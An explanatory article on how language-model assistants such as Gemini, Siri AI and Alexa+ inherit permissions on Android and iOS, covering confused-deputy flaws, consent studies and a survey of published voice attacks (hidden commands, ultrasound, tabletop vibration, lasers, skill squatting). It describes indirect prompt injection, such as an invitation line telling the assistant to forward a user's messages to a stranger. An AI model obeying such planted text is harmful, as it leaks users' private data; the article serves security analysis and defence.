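# Permission inheritance when language models take over device assistants

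## What changes when a language model takes over a device assistant

A device assistant is a program built into a phone, watch, car or speaker that carries out spoken or typed requests, such as setting a timer or calling a relative. Google Assistant, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa became widely known in the 2010s. To be very useful, they needed permissions that few other programs get, such as reading the owner's contacts and notifications from other apps, making calls and sending messages in the owner's name, and sometimes controlling the lights and locks of the house. Owners granted these permissions, or accepted them as defaults, when an assistant could do only what its engineers had specified in advance.

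In 2025 and 2026 all three companies switched their assistants to large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can produce an answer or a decision about what to do next in the same way. The new assistants have kept much of the old access. In permission inheritance, a right that somebody gave to the earlier assistant passes to its successor. Even if the access stays the same, a right that was fairly safe with the old program may be less safe with the new one.

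### The replacement so far

Google made the sharpest break with its old assistant. It planned to retire Assistant on phones in 2025, then postponed this to 2026, according to *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026). In August it emailed users that removal would start on 4 September and take several weeks, and that they could not switch back once the change had reached their device, according to *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (Sharma, 2026). "Hey Google" and a long press of the power button now open Gemini, Google's model-based assistant. By 29 September, Simons could no longer find the option to switch back on any of three phones (*Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, 2026). Phones that don't meet Gemini's minimum requirements or are in unsupported regions can keep Assistant for now,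 and Google's smart speakers and displays still support it.

On 8 June Apple (2026) announced "Siri AI", a rebuilt Siri that can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and act across apps. It came out as a beta on 14 September, according to the dates in Apple's newsroom. Users first had to join a waitlist, which had mostly gone by 6 November, when AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) described instant access in a test. MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) notes that iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and newer but Siri AI only on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer, so two phones with the same operating system can have assistants of quite different design. In the European Union, Siri AI runs on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. It was not available there on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches as of the October statement quoted in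 Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026).

Amazon has released Alexa+ country by country. It announced the assistant in February 2025, according to Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus*, and opened it to all US customers a year later. Canada followed in June 2026. In eleven other countries, most recently Japan on 29 October, Alexa+ was still in what Amazon (2026) calls Early Access, a free trial period for eligible customers. Alexa+ runs on language models from Amazon's Nova family and from Anthropic, and Amazon Prime members can start it by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+", according to Amazon (2026).

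The three companies asked for different amounts of consent. Alexa customers and iPhone owners request the new assistant, but Android owners who had stayed with Google Assistant got Gemini on a date that Google picked. Even someone who says "upgrade to Alexa+" is deciding about the assistant as a whole, and has not necessarily thought about which accounts and devices it will be able to reach.

### One request in two designs

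Take a very ordinary request: "Tell Mum I'll be late."

A command-based assistant matches speech to a fixed list of commands and fills in their blanks. It first turns the sound into text, then compares the text with the list. "Tell Mum I'll be late" matches the command for sending a message, which has blanks for a recipient and a body. The assistant looks up "Mum" in the contact list to get a number and copies "I'll be late" into the body. A routine that an engineer wrote years earlier then sends the message, perhaps after reading it back. Different wording, such as "text my mother I'm running behind", can lead to the same command, but a request that matches nothing on the list gets an apology or a web search.

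Such an assistant could also read an incoming message aloud by sending the text to the part of the program that produced speech. If a message contained the words "call this number", the phone spoke them but did not call, because the words never reached the part of the program that picked commands.

In a model-based assistant, a language model chooses the actions and writes their details. The surrounding software gives the model a single long text containing the manufacturer's standing instructions, the user's request, and descriptions of the available tools, which are functions such as "search the calendar" or "send a message". The model continues this text. When it writes a tool call, including arguments such as a message's recipient and wording, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues, possibly calling more tools, until it produces a final reply.

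If a user says "Tell Mum I'll be late", the model might just send "I'll be late". But it might also search the calendar and find dinner at Mum's at seven, then search the user's text messages and find a notice from the rail company about a forty-minute delay. It could then write "Train's held up, should be with you about 7.40" and pass that to the messaging tool. The user said none of this, but it is probably a better message, which is the reason for building such an assistant.

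Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a longer chain of actions, which Apple demonstrated in June. A presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a football match. Siri took the match schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's old messages, drafted an invitation with a menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator passes data between an index of the user's content, the screen, and the tools that act inside apps. When Siri drafts a message, it can also imitate the user's usual tone and punctuation with that recipient, who may be unable to tell whether Siri or the user chose the words.

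Google reports that in side-by-side tests people succeeded more often with Gemini than with Assistant, which it attributes to the model's better grasp of natural language. Amazon gives the example of telling Alexa+ that you are cold, in response to which it can adjust the temperature. "I'm cold" contains no command, so the assistant has to infer one.

### The vocabulary

A permission is a right, recorded by the operating system or an account, that lets a program access data or perform an action, such as an assistant's right to read the contact list. A grant is the act or record that gives a program a permission, along with any limits on it. For example, when a phone's owner answers a location request by tapping "Allow While Using App", the grant limits when the program may access the phone's location.

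An inherited permission is one that an earlier assistant received and its language-model successor holds without a new decision by the user. Suppose someone let Google Assistant send text messages in 2019. If Gemini can send them from the same phone in 2026 without the owner being asked again, its permission is inherited. How well this describes the actual products varies by setting.

Outside text is anything the assistant reads that its user did not write, such as Mum's last message, the rail company's notice, a calendar invitation or a web page. Nearly all of it is harmless. In an indirect prompt injection, however, an attacker places instructions in outside text so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. (A prompt is the text a model receives as input, and the attack is indirect because the attacker never speaks to the assistant.) For example, a meeting invitation might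 include a line below the agenda telling the assistant to forward the user's recent messages to a certain number. This can work because, as Scientific American explains, outside text may reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions. Nothing in the stream reliably distinguishes instructions from information.

Security researchers called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators let a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run, write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user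 didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who does not have them. The stranger who sent the invitation has no right to send messages from the phone user's number, but the assistant does. If the stranger's text gets the assistant to send one, the assistant is a confused deputy. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because the user at Tymshare could supply only a file name to an otherwise fixed procedure, while text given to a language model can affect which procedure runs.

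Hardy's remedy was the capability, a grant that names a particular action on a particular object, often for one use or a limited time. Under his scheme, a user would have given the compiler a file's name together with the right to write to that file. A user without the right to write to the billing file could not have passed that right on. On a phone, the equivalent would be permission to send one message to Mum within the next minute. An assistant with only that permission could not forward anything to a stranger, whatever instructions the invitation contained, but it could still send Mum a message with the wrong content.

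### Four questions

The risk from any device assistant depends on the answers to four questions, and most disputes about these products concern just one of them. Both assistants in the table have the same permissions, which is the simplest case of inheritance.

| | Command-based assistant | Model-based assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which permissions does it hold? | Read contacts, calendar and text messages; send text messages | The same |
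| Which actions can it choose? | Commands on the list, singly or in routines that the user set up | Any available tool, in any order, with wording that the model writes |
| Whose text can influence the choice? | The user's, or that of anyone who can get words to the microphone | Also that of anyone who can put text where the assistant will read it |
| Which check can stop it? | For example, reading the message back before sending | Perhaps the same read-back, now for words that the user never spoke |

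Replacing a device assistant's model with a language model changes which actions the assistant can take and who can influence them, even if every permission stays the same. Someone who compared the phone's permission settings before and after might see no difference.

The range of actions changes because a permission sets only an outer limit. Within that limit, the old list of commands considerably restricted what an assistant could do, though this went unnoticed. The command to read a message aloud only played it through the loudspeaker, and the command to send one began with the user's dictation. An assistant could hold both permissions for years with no way to go from reading to sending, because no engineer had written a command that joined them. A model can join them whenever the text it generates leads from one action to the other. The switch can also remove abilities. Google promises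 on its help page that Gemini will understand the same commands as Assistant, but Simons found that Gemini lacks some commands that Assistant could carry out offline, and cites users who thought Assistant more reliable for controlling their homes.

Outsiders gain influence because the same language model now reads content and chooses actions. Scientific American quotes the programmer Simon Willison's test for this risk, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can transmit information can be tricked into giving the data to a stranger. The command-based assistant in the table could already read and send private messages, and it even read untrusted content aloud, but that content could not affect which action it chose. With a language model, it can. Researchers have exploited this in real products, including Microsoft 365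 Copilot in 2025. When Scientific American wrote about Siri AI in June 2026, the argument that it was vulnerable still rested on its design, since no independent researcher had yet tested it in ordinary use.

Preventing outside text from influencing an assistant's actions would remove much of what people want from it. The assistant that wrote to Mum about the train did well because it used outside text, the rail company's notice, to decide what to send. Amazon invites families to email school schedules to Alexa+, which adds the dates to their calendar. Apple advertises a feature that can bring up a confirmation code from the user's email during a call to an airline, without being asked. The hard part is letting the assistant use dates from a school's email without following instructions in it, whether they come from the school or someone imitating it.

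A model may also detect a suspicious instruction and ignore it, which no list of commands could do. But if an invitation contained an instruction to forward messages to strangers, the command-based assistant had no means of following it. The model-based assistant can follow it, so its safety depends on the model rejecting such instructions every time, or on a check outside the model that catches its mistakes.

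Apple promises that its servers neither store personal data from requests nor make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and it lets outside experts inspect the system. If Apple keeps this promise, users are protected from Apple and from people who intercept the data in transit. But encryption doesn't stop Siri from using a permission it has to send a message to the wrong person.

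## How Android and iOS give an assistant its permissions

Android treats the phone's assistant as an app. It usually comes preinstalled and has powers that few other apps get, but it appears in the settings with the others, and the owner can replace it with another company's app. Siri is part of the iPhone's operating system and has no settings page for turning its access to contacts and messages on or off. Under both designs, though, the system decides whether to allow an action by checking which program requested it.

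### How an Android app gets permissions

When someone installs an Android app, the phone normally assigns it a user ID, a number that no other app shares. Google took the idea from Linux, the system underneath Android, which used these IDs to separate people sharing a computer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs each app separately under its own ID and stops it from opening another app's files or making phone calls without permission. According to *Application Sandbox*, part of Google's documentation for the Android Open Source Project, every app runs in a sandbox of this kind, including Google's own.

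An app reaches beyond its sandbox by asking a system process to act for it. To text "I'll be late" to Mum, for example, the assistant passes her number and the message to the system's messaging service. The kernel attaches the assistant's user ID to the request, so the assistant cannot impersonate another app. The messaging service checks whether that ID has the SEND_SMS permission, then sends the message or refuses.

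Google sorts permissions by how much harm an app could do with them, according to the Android Developers guide *Permissions on Android*. Android grants install-time permissions, such as internet access, automatically when the owner installs the app. Access to contacts, location, the microphone and text messages requires runtime permissions, which an app gets when the owner taps "Allow" in a system prompt. Android groups closely related permissions into one prompt to save the owner trouble. The prompt for text messages covers both reading and sending them, so one tap can give an assistant the permissions it needs to forward a private conversation.

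Owners do not control signature permissions, which Android gives only to apps signed with the same certificate as the software that defined the permission. The Android Open Source Project's rules for phone makers limit privileged permissions to apps that the manufacturer loaded into protected system folders. Since Android 9, a phone will not start if such an app is missing from the manufacturer's allowlist. One assistant can hold permissions of several classes. For the Google Assistant package, Bayton's *System app database* lists READ_SMS, a runtime permission, and a permission for controlling media playback that Android reserves for signed or privileged apps.

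Android classes reading notifications as "special access", which the owner turns on in a settings page rather than a pop-up. Once it is on, Android passes the app the notifications that other apps post, including messages from chat apps whose stored conversations the sandbox would otherwise protect. The app can also press the buttons on a notification, including "Reply". So an assistant with notification access can read and answer messages in a chat app that has never given it any access.

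Android attaches all these grants to the app package, not to the code it contained when they were granted. If the developer issues an update signed with the right key, the app keeps its user ID and permissions. A company could therefore replace a list of commands with a language model, and Android would show the owner nothing as long as the new version needed no further permissions. This is the simplest form of permission inheritance. It is a side effect of a sensible rule, since few people would want to approve their contacts permission again after every bug fix.

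### The assistant role

Android 10 introduced roles, according to the Android Open Source Project. A role is a job on the phone, such as web browser or text-messaging app, that comes with requirements and privileges. Only one app at a time can hold the assistant role. The project's *Android roles* lists two ways to qualify: the app can respond to a request for help with whatever is on the screen, or it can supply a voice service that Android keeps running in the background.

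When the owner speaks the wake phrase or holds down the power button, Android opens the app in the assistant role and passes it the name of the app on the screen. It can also pass along the text on the screen and a screenshot. The owner can turn off both in the settings, and an app can exclude its own window, as banking apps often do. Otherwise, Android can share the open conversation or web page without prompting the owner. Much of what the assistant receives this way is text the owner didn't write.

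The role can also give an app access to text messages and the call log. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*, the permissions for both are "hard-restricted", so an app cannot get them, even with the owner's consent, unless it is on an allowlist, and needing them for a role is one way onto that list. Android Developers' *RoleManagerCompat* says the assistant will be able to access both, but does not make clear whether the role itself grants the permissions or only allows the app to ask for them. Moltmann's *Merge changes from topic "AssistantRoleHack"*, the 2019 code that added the role, granted all the text-message permissions and the permission to read the call log. But it also contained a programmer's reminder to change this before release, so that the role would enable the permissions without granting them.

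The phone app role also grants access to contacts, the microphone and the camera, whereas an assistant needs ordinary runtime permissions for those. But a manufacturer can grant permissions in advance to an app it ships, so the owner of a new phone may never have seen a prompt for the assistant that came with it.

Most apps that want a role can show a dialog asking for it. Künneth explains in *On building a digital assistant for the rest of us (part 3)* that this does not work for the assistant role, so the owner has to find the right page in the settings. Manufacturers can assign the role before a device is sold. In Moltmann's code, a vacant role reverted to the manufacturer's choice unless the owner had explicitly selected "none".

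Android withdraws a role's privileges when an app loses the role, according to Android Developers' *RoleManager*. But the app keeps notification access and any contacts permission the owner granted in a separate prompt, so switching to another assistant doesn't necessarily cut off the old one.

A rival assistant that replaces the old one may not get all of its permissions. Android Authority reported in *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) that early versions of Android 16 gave the permission to call functions inside other apps only to system apps in the assistant role. The phone's permissions also don't cover everything an assistant can access. Gemini, for example, can reach a user's email through Google's servers, under settings in the Google account.

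### Siri as part of the iPhone's system

iOS also runs each downloaded app in a sandbox, and it uses two kinds of record to give the app access to data and functions outside it. The first is an entitlement, a statement in the app's code signature that the app may use a certain system function, such as the health data store. Apple controls which entitlements a developer can include, and changing one after the app is signed invalidates the signature. The owner never sees entitlements, but the second kind of record is the owner's answer to a consent prompt, which appears the first time an app tries to reach a type of data such as location, contacts or photos. iOS records the answer for that app and that type of data, and the owner can change it later in the settings.

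Some functions need both an entitlement and the owner's consent. An app that tracks runs, for example, must have the health data entitlement before it can ask the owner for access. For most of the iPhone's history, iOS had no prompt that let a downloaded app ask to read the owner's text messages or other apps' notifications. An Android app could read both if it held the right role or the owner had turned on the right setting.

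Developers write a line of explanation for each iOS prompt, and it seems to affect whether people agree. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which people were significantly more likely to agree when a prompt included such a line. Consent to a prompt thus depends partly on what the developer chose to tell people about the app's purpose at the time.

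Siri doesn't go through this process. Apple builds its own system software with private entitlements that outside developers cannot get, and these let Siri look up a contact or send a message without a permission prompt. The owner decides whether to turn Siri on, normally while setting up the phone. The owner also has a few narrower controls, such as Siri's own entry in the list of programs that use location and a setting that stops Siri from learning from a particular app.

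An app that worked with Siri through SiriKit, Apple's older framework, had to prompt the user for permission to use Siri. The user's answer didn't limit what Siri could reach elsewhere on the phone.

When Siri calls code inside an app, the app's permissions apply. Suppose someone asks how far they ran this week. Siri calls a function in their run-tracking app. The function reads the health data using the consent that the device's owner gave to that app, then returns the distance to Siri. If the owner had refused the app access to health data, the function could not use Siri's privileges to read it. Nor does the app gain Siri's access to messages, although Siri can pass it some text from a message as part of a request. An app's permissions also apply on Android, because a function that the assistant calls runs inside the app that supplies it.

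| | Assistant on Android | Siri on iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission? | The assistant's app, under its user ID | Apple's system software |
| Who granted it? | The owner, through prompts, settings and the choice of assistant; the manufacturer for pregranted and privileged permissions | Apple, through private entitlements |
| When did the owner have a say? | At a first-use prompt or on a settings page; possibly never for a preinstalled assistant | When turning Siri on; separately for location |
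| How can the owner revoke it? | Turn off individual permissions and notification access, or choose another assistant, which removes only the role's privileges | Turn Siri off, or use the few narrower controls |
| Whose permissions apply to code in another app? | The other app's | The other app's |

Android gives the owner more settings to inspect and switch off than iOS does. The owner hasn't necessarily made more of the decisions, though, since the manufacturer may have chosen many of the settings first.

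### What the permission check leaves out

An assistant might send a text in any of three situations. The user dictates it word for word. The user asks the assistant to tell Mum about a delay, and the model works out the wording from the rail company's notice. Or the user asks for a summary of the day's meetings, and an invitation from a stranger contains an instruction to text the stranger a copy of the calendar. On Android, the messaging service receives the same three items each time, namely a phone number, the message text and the assistant's user ID. Because the assistant has the SEND_SMS permission, all three messages go out unless another check blocks them.

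The permission check depends on which program is calling, not on whose words led to the call. The same is true of Siri's entitlements, which also describe a program. Ignoring the source of the words mattered less when a fixed list of commands limited which words could lead to which call.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, draw the same connection between confused deputies on Android and software built on language models. They define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil the user's request, even if the program has permission for it. Android instead checks an action against the app's permissions, which stay the same from one request to the next, so its check doesn't account for what a particular request needs.

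Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T(q) is usually not known in advance. An operating system can look up a user ID in a table, but it can't look up what a user meant by a request. Read strictly, "Tell Mum I'll be late" doesn't require a search of the calendar, but many users would be glad of one.

### Permission re-delegation between Android apps

Android apps were confused deputies long before they contained language models. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a task for an app without it. By sending a message to the first app, the second gets the task done even though the device's owner refused it the permission or was never asked.

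The researchers examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. Of these, 320 (37%) might have been vulnerable because they had significant permissions and at least one background component that any other app could call. To check for actual flaws, the researchers traced paths through the preinstalled apps' code from components that other apps could call to protected functions, then wrote attacks to test those paths. The attacks confirmed 15 flaws in five of the 16 preinstalled apps, and none showed anything on the screen. The search probably missed other flaws because the tracing tool could not follow every kind of connection in the code.

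The Settings app had one of the simplest flaws. When the owner pressed its Wi-Fi button, the visible part of the app sent a message to a hidden part, which turned Wi-Fi on or off. The hidden part also controlled Bluetooth and GPS, and it accepted messages from any app on the phone, so an app with no permissions could switch all three. Google's programmers had evidently assumed that only their own button would send the message.

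Felt and colleagues proposed a defence called IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication, the technical name for messages between running programs. When a requesting app R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces D's permissions to those that both apps have:

new P(D) = P(D) ∩ P(R)

Here P(D) is the set of permissions that D holds, and ∩ means the overlap of two sets. If a game without SEND_SMS messages a dialler that has it, the dialler can't send a text while handling the game's request. The reduction also applies along a chain of apps, so the game can't avoid it by going through a third app. The system starts a separate copy of the dialler for the game, so the dialler keeps its full permissions when its owner uses it. In tests on a modified version of Android, this scheme stopped every attack the researchers had built.

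A drawback of the new rule was that some apps would have needed permissions they never used themselves, just to ask another app for help. Beer Cloud, an app that found bars serving a given beer, used another app to scan the barcode on a bottle. Under the rule, Beer Cloud would have needed permission to use the camera.

The researchers also left a gap on purpose. IPC Inspection does nothing when an app asks another for information and the answer misleads it into doing something harmful. They considered such attacks uncommon, and closing the gap would have broken too much. For instance, Beer Cloud gets a barcode from a scanner app and sends it to its server with the user's location, but the scanner has no location permission. If Beer Cloud lost every permission the scanner lacked when it received the scanner's answer, it could never look up a nearby bar.

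Most outside text reaches a model-based assistant through this gap. When the assistant requests today's emails, the answer includes whatever a stranger wrote. Such exchanges were uncommon among apps in 2011, but assistants now ordinarily work this way. Reducing the assistant's permissions to the stranger's would prevent the stranger from using them, but it would also prevent the assistant from replying to an email it had just read or adding a date mentioned in it to the calendar.

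Android closed many of the older openings, and Google confirmed and fixed several of the reported flaws. Apps written for Android 9 or later can no longer make their files readable by every other app, a practice that the Android Open Source Project links to confused deputy flaws. Since Android 12, developers have had to state whether other apps may start a component that responds to outside messages, so they are less likely to leave one open by accident. Such flaws persisted, though. In 2020, Demissie, Ceccato and Shar tested a new detection method on 595 open-source apps and found that 30 were vulnerable.

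Android 12 also added a way to record on whose behalf an app is acting. Android Developers' *AttributionSource* gives the example of app A asking app B for contacts, which B gets from app C. The system can record the chain A → B → C and check permissions along it, so B doesn't have to check A's permissions itself. Similarly, when an app asks the phone's speech recognizer to listen, the recognizer can attribute the microphone use to that app, according to OmniROM's *Runtime permission attribution improvements*, a copy of the relevant change to Android's code.

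This comes closer to tracking whose request led to an action, but every link in the chain is an app with a user ID. The person who sent a calendar invitation has no user ID on the phone, and neither does the invitation's text. If the assistant follows an instruction in that text, the chain begins with the assistant.

### Consent at one moment, use at another

Even a check that correctly identifies the calling program relies on a decision the owner may have made years earlier. Wijesekera and colleagues investigated how well such decisions suited later situations, using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. On this view, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the setting, so the same access can be fine in one situation and a violation in another.

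In the 2015 field study "Android Permissions Remystified", 36 people used modified Android phones as their main phones for a week. The phones ran Android 4.1, which asked for all of an app's permissions at installation and didn't let people refuse only some of them. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters of these came when the person had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% when the screen was off. Many requests were trivial, such as checking for a network connection. But apps also obtained locations and other sensitive data, or sent text messages, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, which is far too often to show a prompt each time.

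At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 wanted to block at least one. They would have blocked 29% of requests from an app they were using, but 43% from one running out of sight. The most common objection was that the app did not need the data to do its job, as when one participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

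The study had only 36 participants, recruited through an online advertisement, and they judged the requests after the event. As the researchers point out, some may also have been wrong about what an app needed. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) addressed some of these limitations in a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, which followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. Participants' phones occasionally asked them, shortly after an app used a permission, whether they would have allowed it. The team then compared these answers with what different permission systems would have done. Asking once, at first use, matched people's wishes 84% of the time, compared with 25% for approval at installation.

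The change to runtime prompts was a large improvement, but it still left about one decision in six wrong, mostly because the system applied a person's first answer to every later situation. Software made about a quarter as many errors when it predicted each person's choice from their earlier answers, the app on the screen, and habits such as how they locked the phone. It was meant to show a prompt only when its prediction was uncertain.

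Both studies describe versions of Android that Google has since replaced. Android 6, released in 2015, introduced the runtime prompts that the second study evaluated. Later versions let the owner allow location access only while using an app, or allow access just once, and show an indicator when an app turns on the microphone or camera. These changes address the first study's findings fairly directly, especially those on access by apps that are not visible on screen.

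These options fit assistants less well. "While using the app" is easy to apply to a map, but an assistant may listen for its wake phrase all day, and Android exempts the app that provides the voice service from some of its limits on background use. Granting access once at a time would be tiresome for people who use an assistant to send every message. Neither study covered assistants, so the figure of one in six can't be assumed to apply to them, but the reason for the errors does apply. Somebody who let an assistant read text messages aloud in the car agreed to that use in that setting. When a language model searches the same messages to work out what to say to Mum, Android treats it as the same app using the same permission.

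Since Android 11, the system has also withdrawn runtime permissions from apps the owner has not used for a few months. An assistant in daily use keeps its permissions, even if an update has replaced the program the owner granted them to.

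## How voice attacks worked on the older assistants

A command-based assistant accepted commands from almost anyone whose voice reached its microphone, and the operating system checked only the assistant's own permissions. *Cocaine Noodles*, a 2015 paper by Vaidya and colleagues, pointed out that Siri and Google Now, the forerunner of Google Assistant, did not distinguish their owners from other people. Any protection came from the building. According to *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020), people near the device counted as legitimate users, while walls, locked doors and closed windows kept everyone else away.

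A stranger shouting "OK Google, call this number" across a room would probably alert the owner, who could cancel the call. Between 2015 and 2022, researchers therefore looked for commands the owner would not notice, or that an attacker could give from outside the room.

### Speech that people heard as noise

Speech recognition software of the time reduced a recording to a small set of measurements, mainly of its strongest frequencies, while people use much more of the sound. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) removed as much as they could from spoken commands while keeping them recognisable to the software. The resulting commands were hard for people to understand.

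The team played three such commands through loudspeakers in a conference room, with recorded background noise, about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 running Google's app. Paid online workers tried to transcribe the same commands. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" 95% of the time, slightly more often than the normal version, but only 22% of the workers' transcriptions had the right meaning. The phones recognised "Turn on airplane mode" 45% of the time, and 24% of transcriptions were right. "Call 911" failed because people understood it in 94% of trials, while the phones recognised it in only 40%. The researchers had believed it was unintelligible, but they were poor judges because they already knew what it said. The phones recognised nothing beyond 3.5 metres.

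An attacker who knew the recognition software in detail could do much better. For CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, researchers made a recording that the software understood in 82 of 100 attempts from half a metre away. Of 377 human transcriptions of commands made this way, one captured the meaning. Generating the recording took 32 hours, but an attacker could then reuse it indefinitely. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) later described attacks that depended much less on knowing the particular model, microphone and loudspeaker.

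Carlini and colleagues also tested some defences. A beep after each command is easy to add, but people learn to ignore it. Audio puzzles meant to be solvable only by humans were ineffective, since Google's speech recognition perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of Google's own puzzles. The best result came from a program trained to spot distorted commands. It caught 99.8% of those made in the same way as its training examples and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal commands. It caught only 69% of the commands made for Sphinx, which were not in its training data.

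### Ultrasound and vibrating tables

Distorted speech is still audible. In 2017 two groups published attacks that made no audible sound at all, by exploiting an imperfection in microphones.

A microphone has a thin membrane that moves with the air pressure, and electronics that convert the movement into a voltage. Ideally the voltage would be proportional to the incoming sound s. Real microphones add a small term that depends on the square of s:

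output = A·s + B·s²

A microphone that receives a signal s outputs roughly As + Bs², where A and B are constants that differ between microphones. An attacker can play a tone too high for people to hear and vary its strength in step with a recorded voice v, so that s = (1 + v) × tone. Squaring s produces components at even higher frequencies, which the phone filters out, and a component proportional to 1 + 2v + v², which contains the voice at ordinary speaking frequencies. The recognition software therefore receives a spoken command, although the attacker played only ultrasound.

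In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 models of phone, watch, tablet, computer, smart speaker and car, with seven speech recognition systems that included Siri, Google Now and Alexa. It worked on nearly all of them, but the range varied widely. An iPhone 4s responded from 175 cm and an Amazon Echo from 165 cm, while an iPhone 6 Plus woke only when the source was within 2 cm, and then didn't recognise the command. With simulated street noise, an Apple Watch still woke in 90% of attempts but carried out "turn on airplane mode" in only 30%. The other group's paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), describes ranges of more than three metres for an Android phone and more than two for an Echo. According to Sugawara and colleagues, researchers had extended the range to about 7.6 metres by 2018, but they needed 61 loudspeakers.

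The obvious fix is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. The attack worked poorly on the iPhone 6 Plus, which suggests that manufacturers could build one. For devices already in people's homes, Zhang and colleagues proposed software that looks for traces the conversion leaves in the recording. Their detector made no mistakes, but they tested it on only 14 recordings. The 2023 survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* also lists EarArray, a detection method from 2021.

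In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small vibrating disc to the underside of a table and sent ultrasonic commands through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones, 11 with Google Assistant and four with Siri. It also worked at nine metres along an aluminium strip, the longest the team could buy. Fibreboard reduced the range to about half a metre, and a plastic tabletop stopped the attack.

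Earlier attacks had mostly given a single command and ignored the reply. Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table. Their first command turned the phone's volume so low that a person nearby would hardly notice it speaking. They could then tell the assistant to read out a new text message containing a login code, and the hidden microphone picked up the answer. In another demonstration, they made the victim's phone call a friend and used an imitation of the owner's voice to ask for a laboratory's access code. None of five volunteers noticed the attack when they weren't looking at the screen.

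The cheapest defence in these papers is a tablecloth with a soft non-woven backing. It blocked every attempted attack, while three sheets of paper or a hard plastic phone case did not. Yan and colleagues also found unusual high frequencies in the recordings of their attack, which software could use to detect it.

### Commands by laser

Microphones respond to light as well as sound. Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser through the small opening in a device's case and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded voice. The microphone produced an electrical signal as if it had received sound.

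The researchers tested laser attacks on 17 devices with Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal assistant. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised four different commands, each three times in a row. For Portal they dropped one of the four, because it never understood the word "laser". With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's, they controlled a Google Home and an Echo Plus from 110 metres, the length of their corridor. The attack worked on phones and tablets only with a stronger beam and from 5 to 20 metres away. In a more realistic test, they sent commands from a bell tower to a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill 75 metres away, through closed double glazing.

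The attack needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, so a phone in somebody's pocket is a much harder target than a speaker by a window. The device's lights also still come on when it receives a command. Sugawara and colleagues suggested putting an opaque barrier in front of the microphone's membrane, shaped to let sound around it, and comparing input from the device's microphones, since a narrow beam reaches only one of them. A wide beam might defeat that check. Asking a randomly chosen question before each command would stop an attacker who couldn't hear it.

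### Attacks through Alexa's own features

Amazon let outside developers add voice apps, called skills, to Alexa. Users could open a skill by saying its name, and from April 2017 they did not have to enable it first. An attacker could therefore publish a skill and wait for Alexa to open it by mistake.

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, measured how often such mistakes might happen. They took 11,460 recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 single words and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa got 69% right. Most of the errors followed no pattern, so an attacker couldn't use them, but Alexa misheard 24 of the words the same way each time. It turned "coal" into "call", and "boil" almost always into the surname "Boyle".

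In skill squatting, an attacker gives a malicious skill a name that Alexa is likely to substitute for a popular one. The user speaks the command, so the attacker doesn't have to get a sound into anybody's home. In the researchers' tests, Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 91.7% of the words it consistently misheard. The researchers could also choose names that worked mainly on speakers from one region or of one gender. But "at least once" is a generous standard, and for ethical reasons the team worked in a developer environment and never published a malicious skill. A later defence, *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), protected about 91% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of about 20%.

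A smart speaker has a loudspeaker and a microphone in the same case. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found that an Echo would obey commands in audio it was playing itself. An attacker could play such audio by persuading the Echo's owner to open a radio station skill, which worked from anywhere and on many devices at once. A visitor could also connect a phone to the Echo by Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds, and reconnect later from outside. The Bluetooth method worked at all three volunteer households the researchers visited, in two cases from eight metres away with two walls in between.

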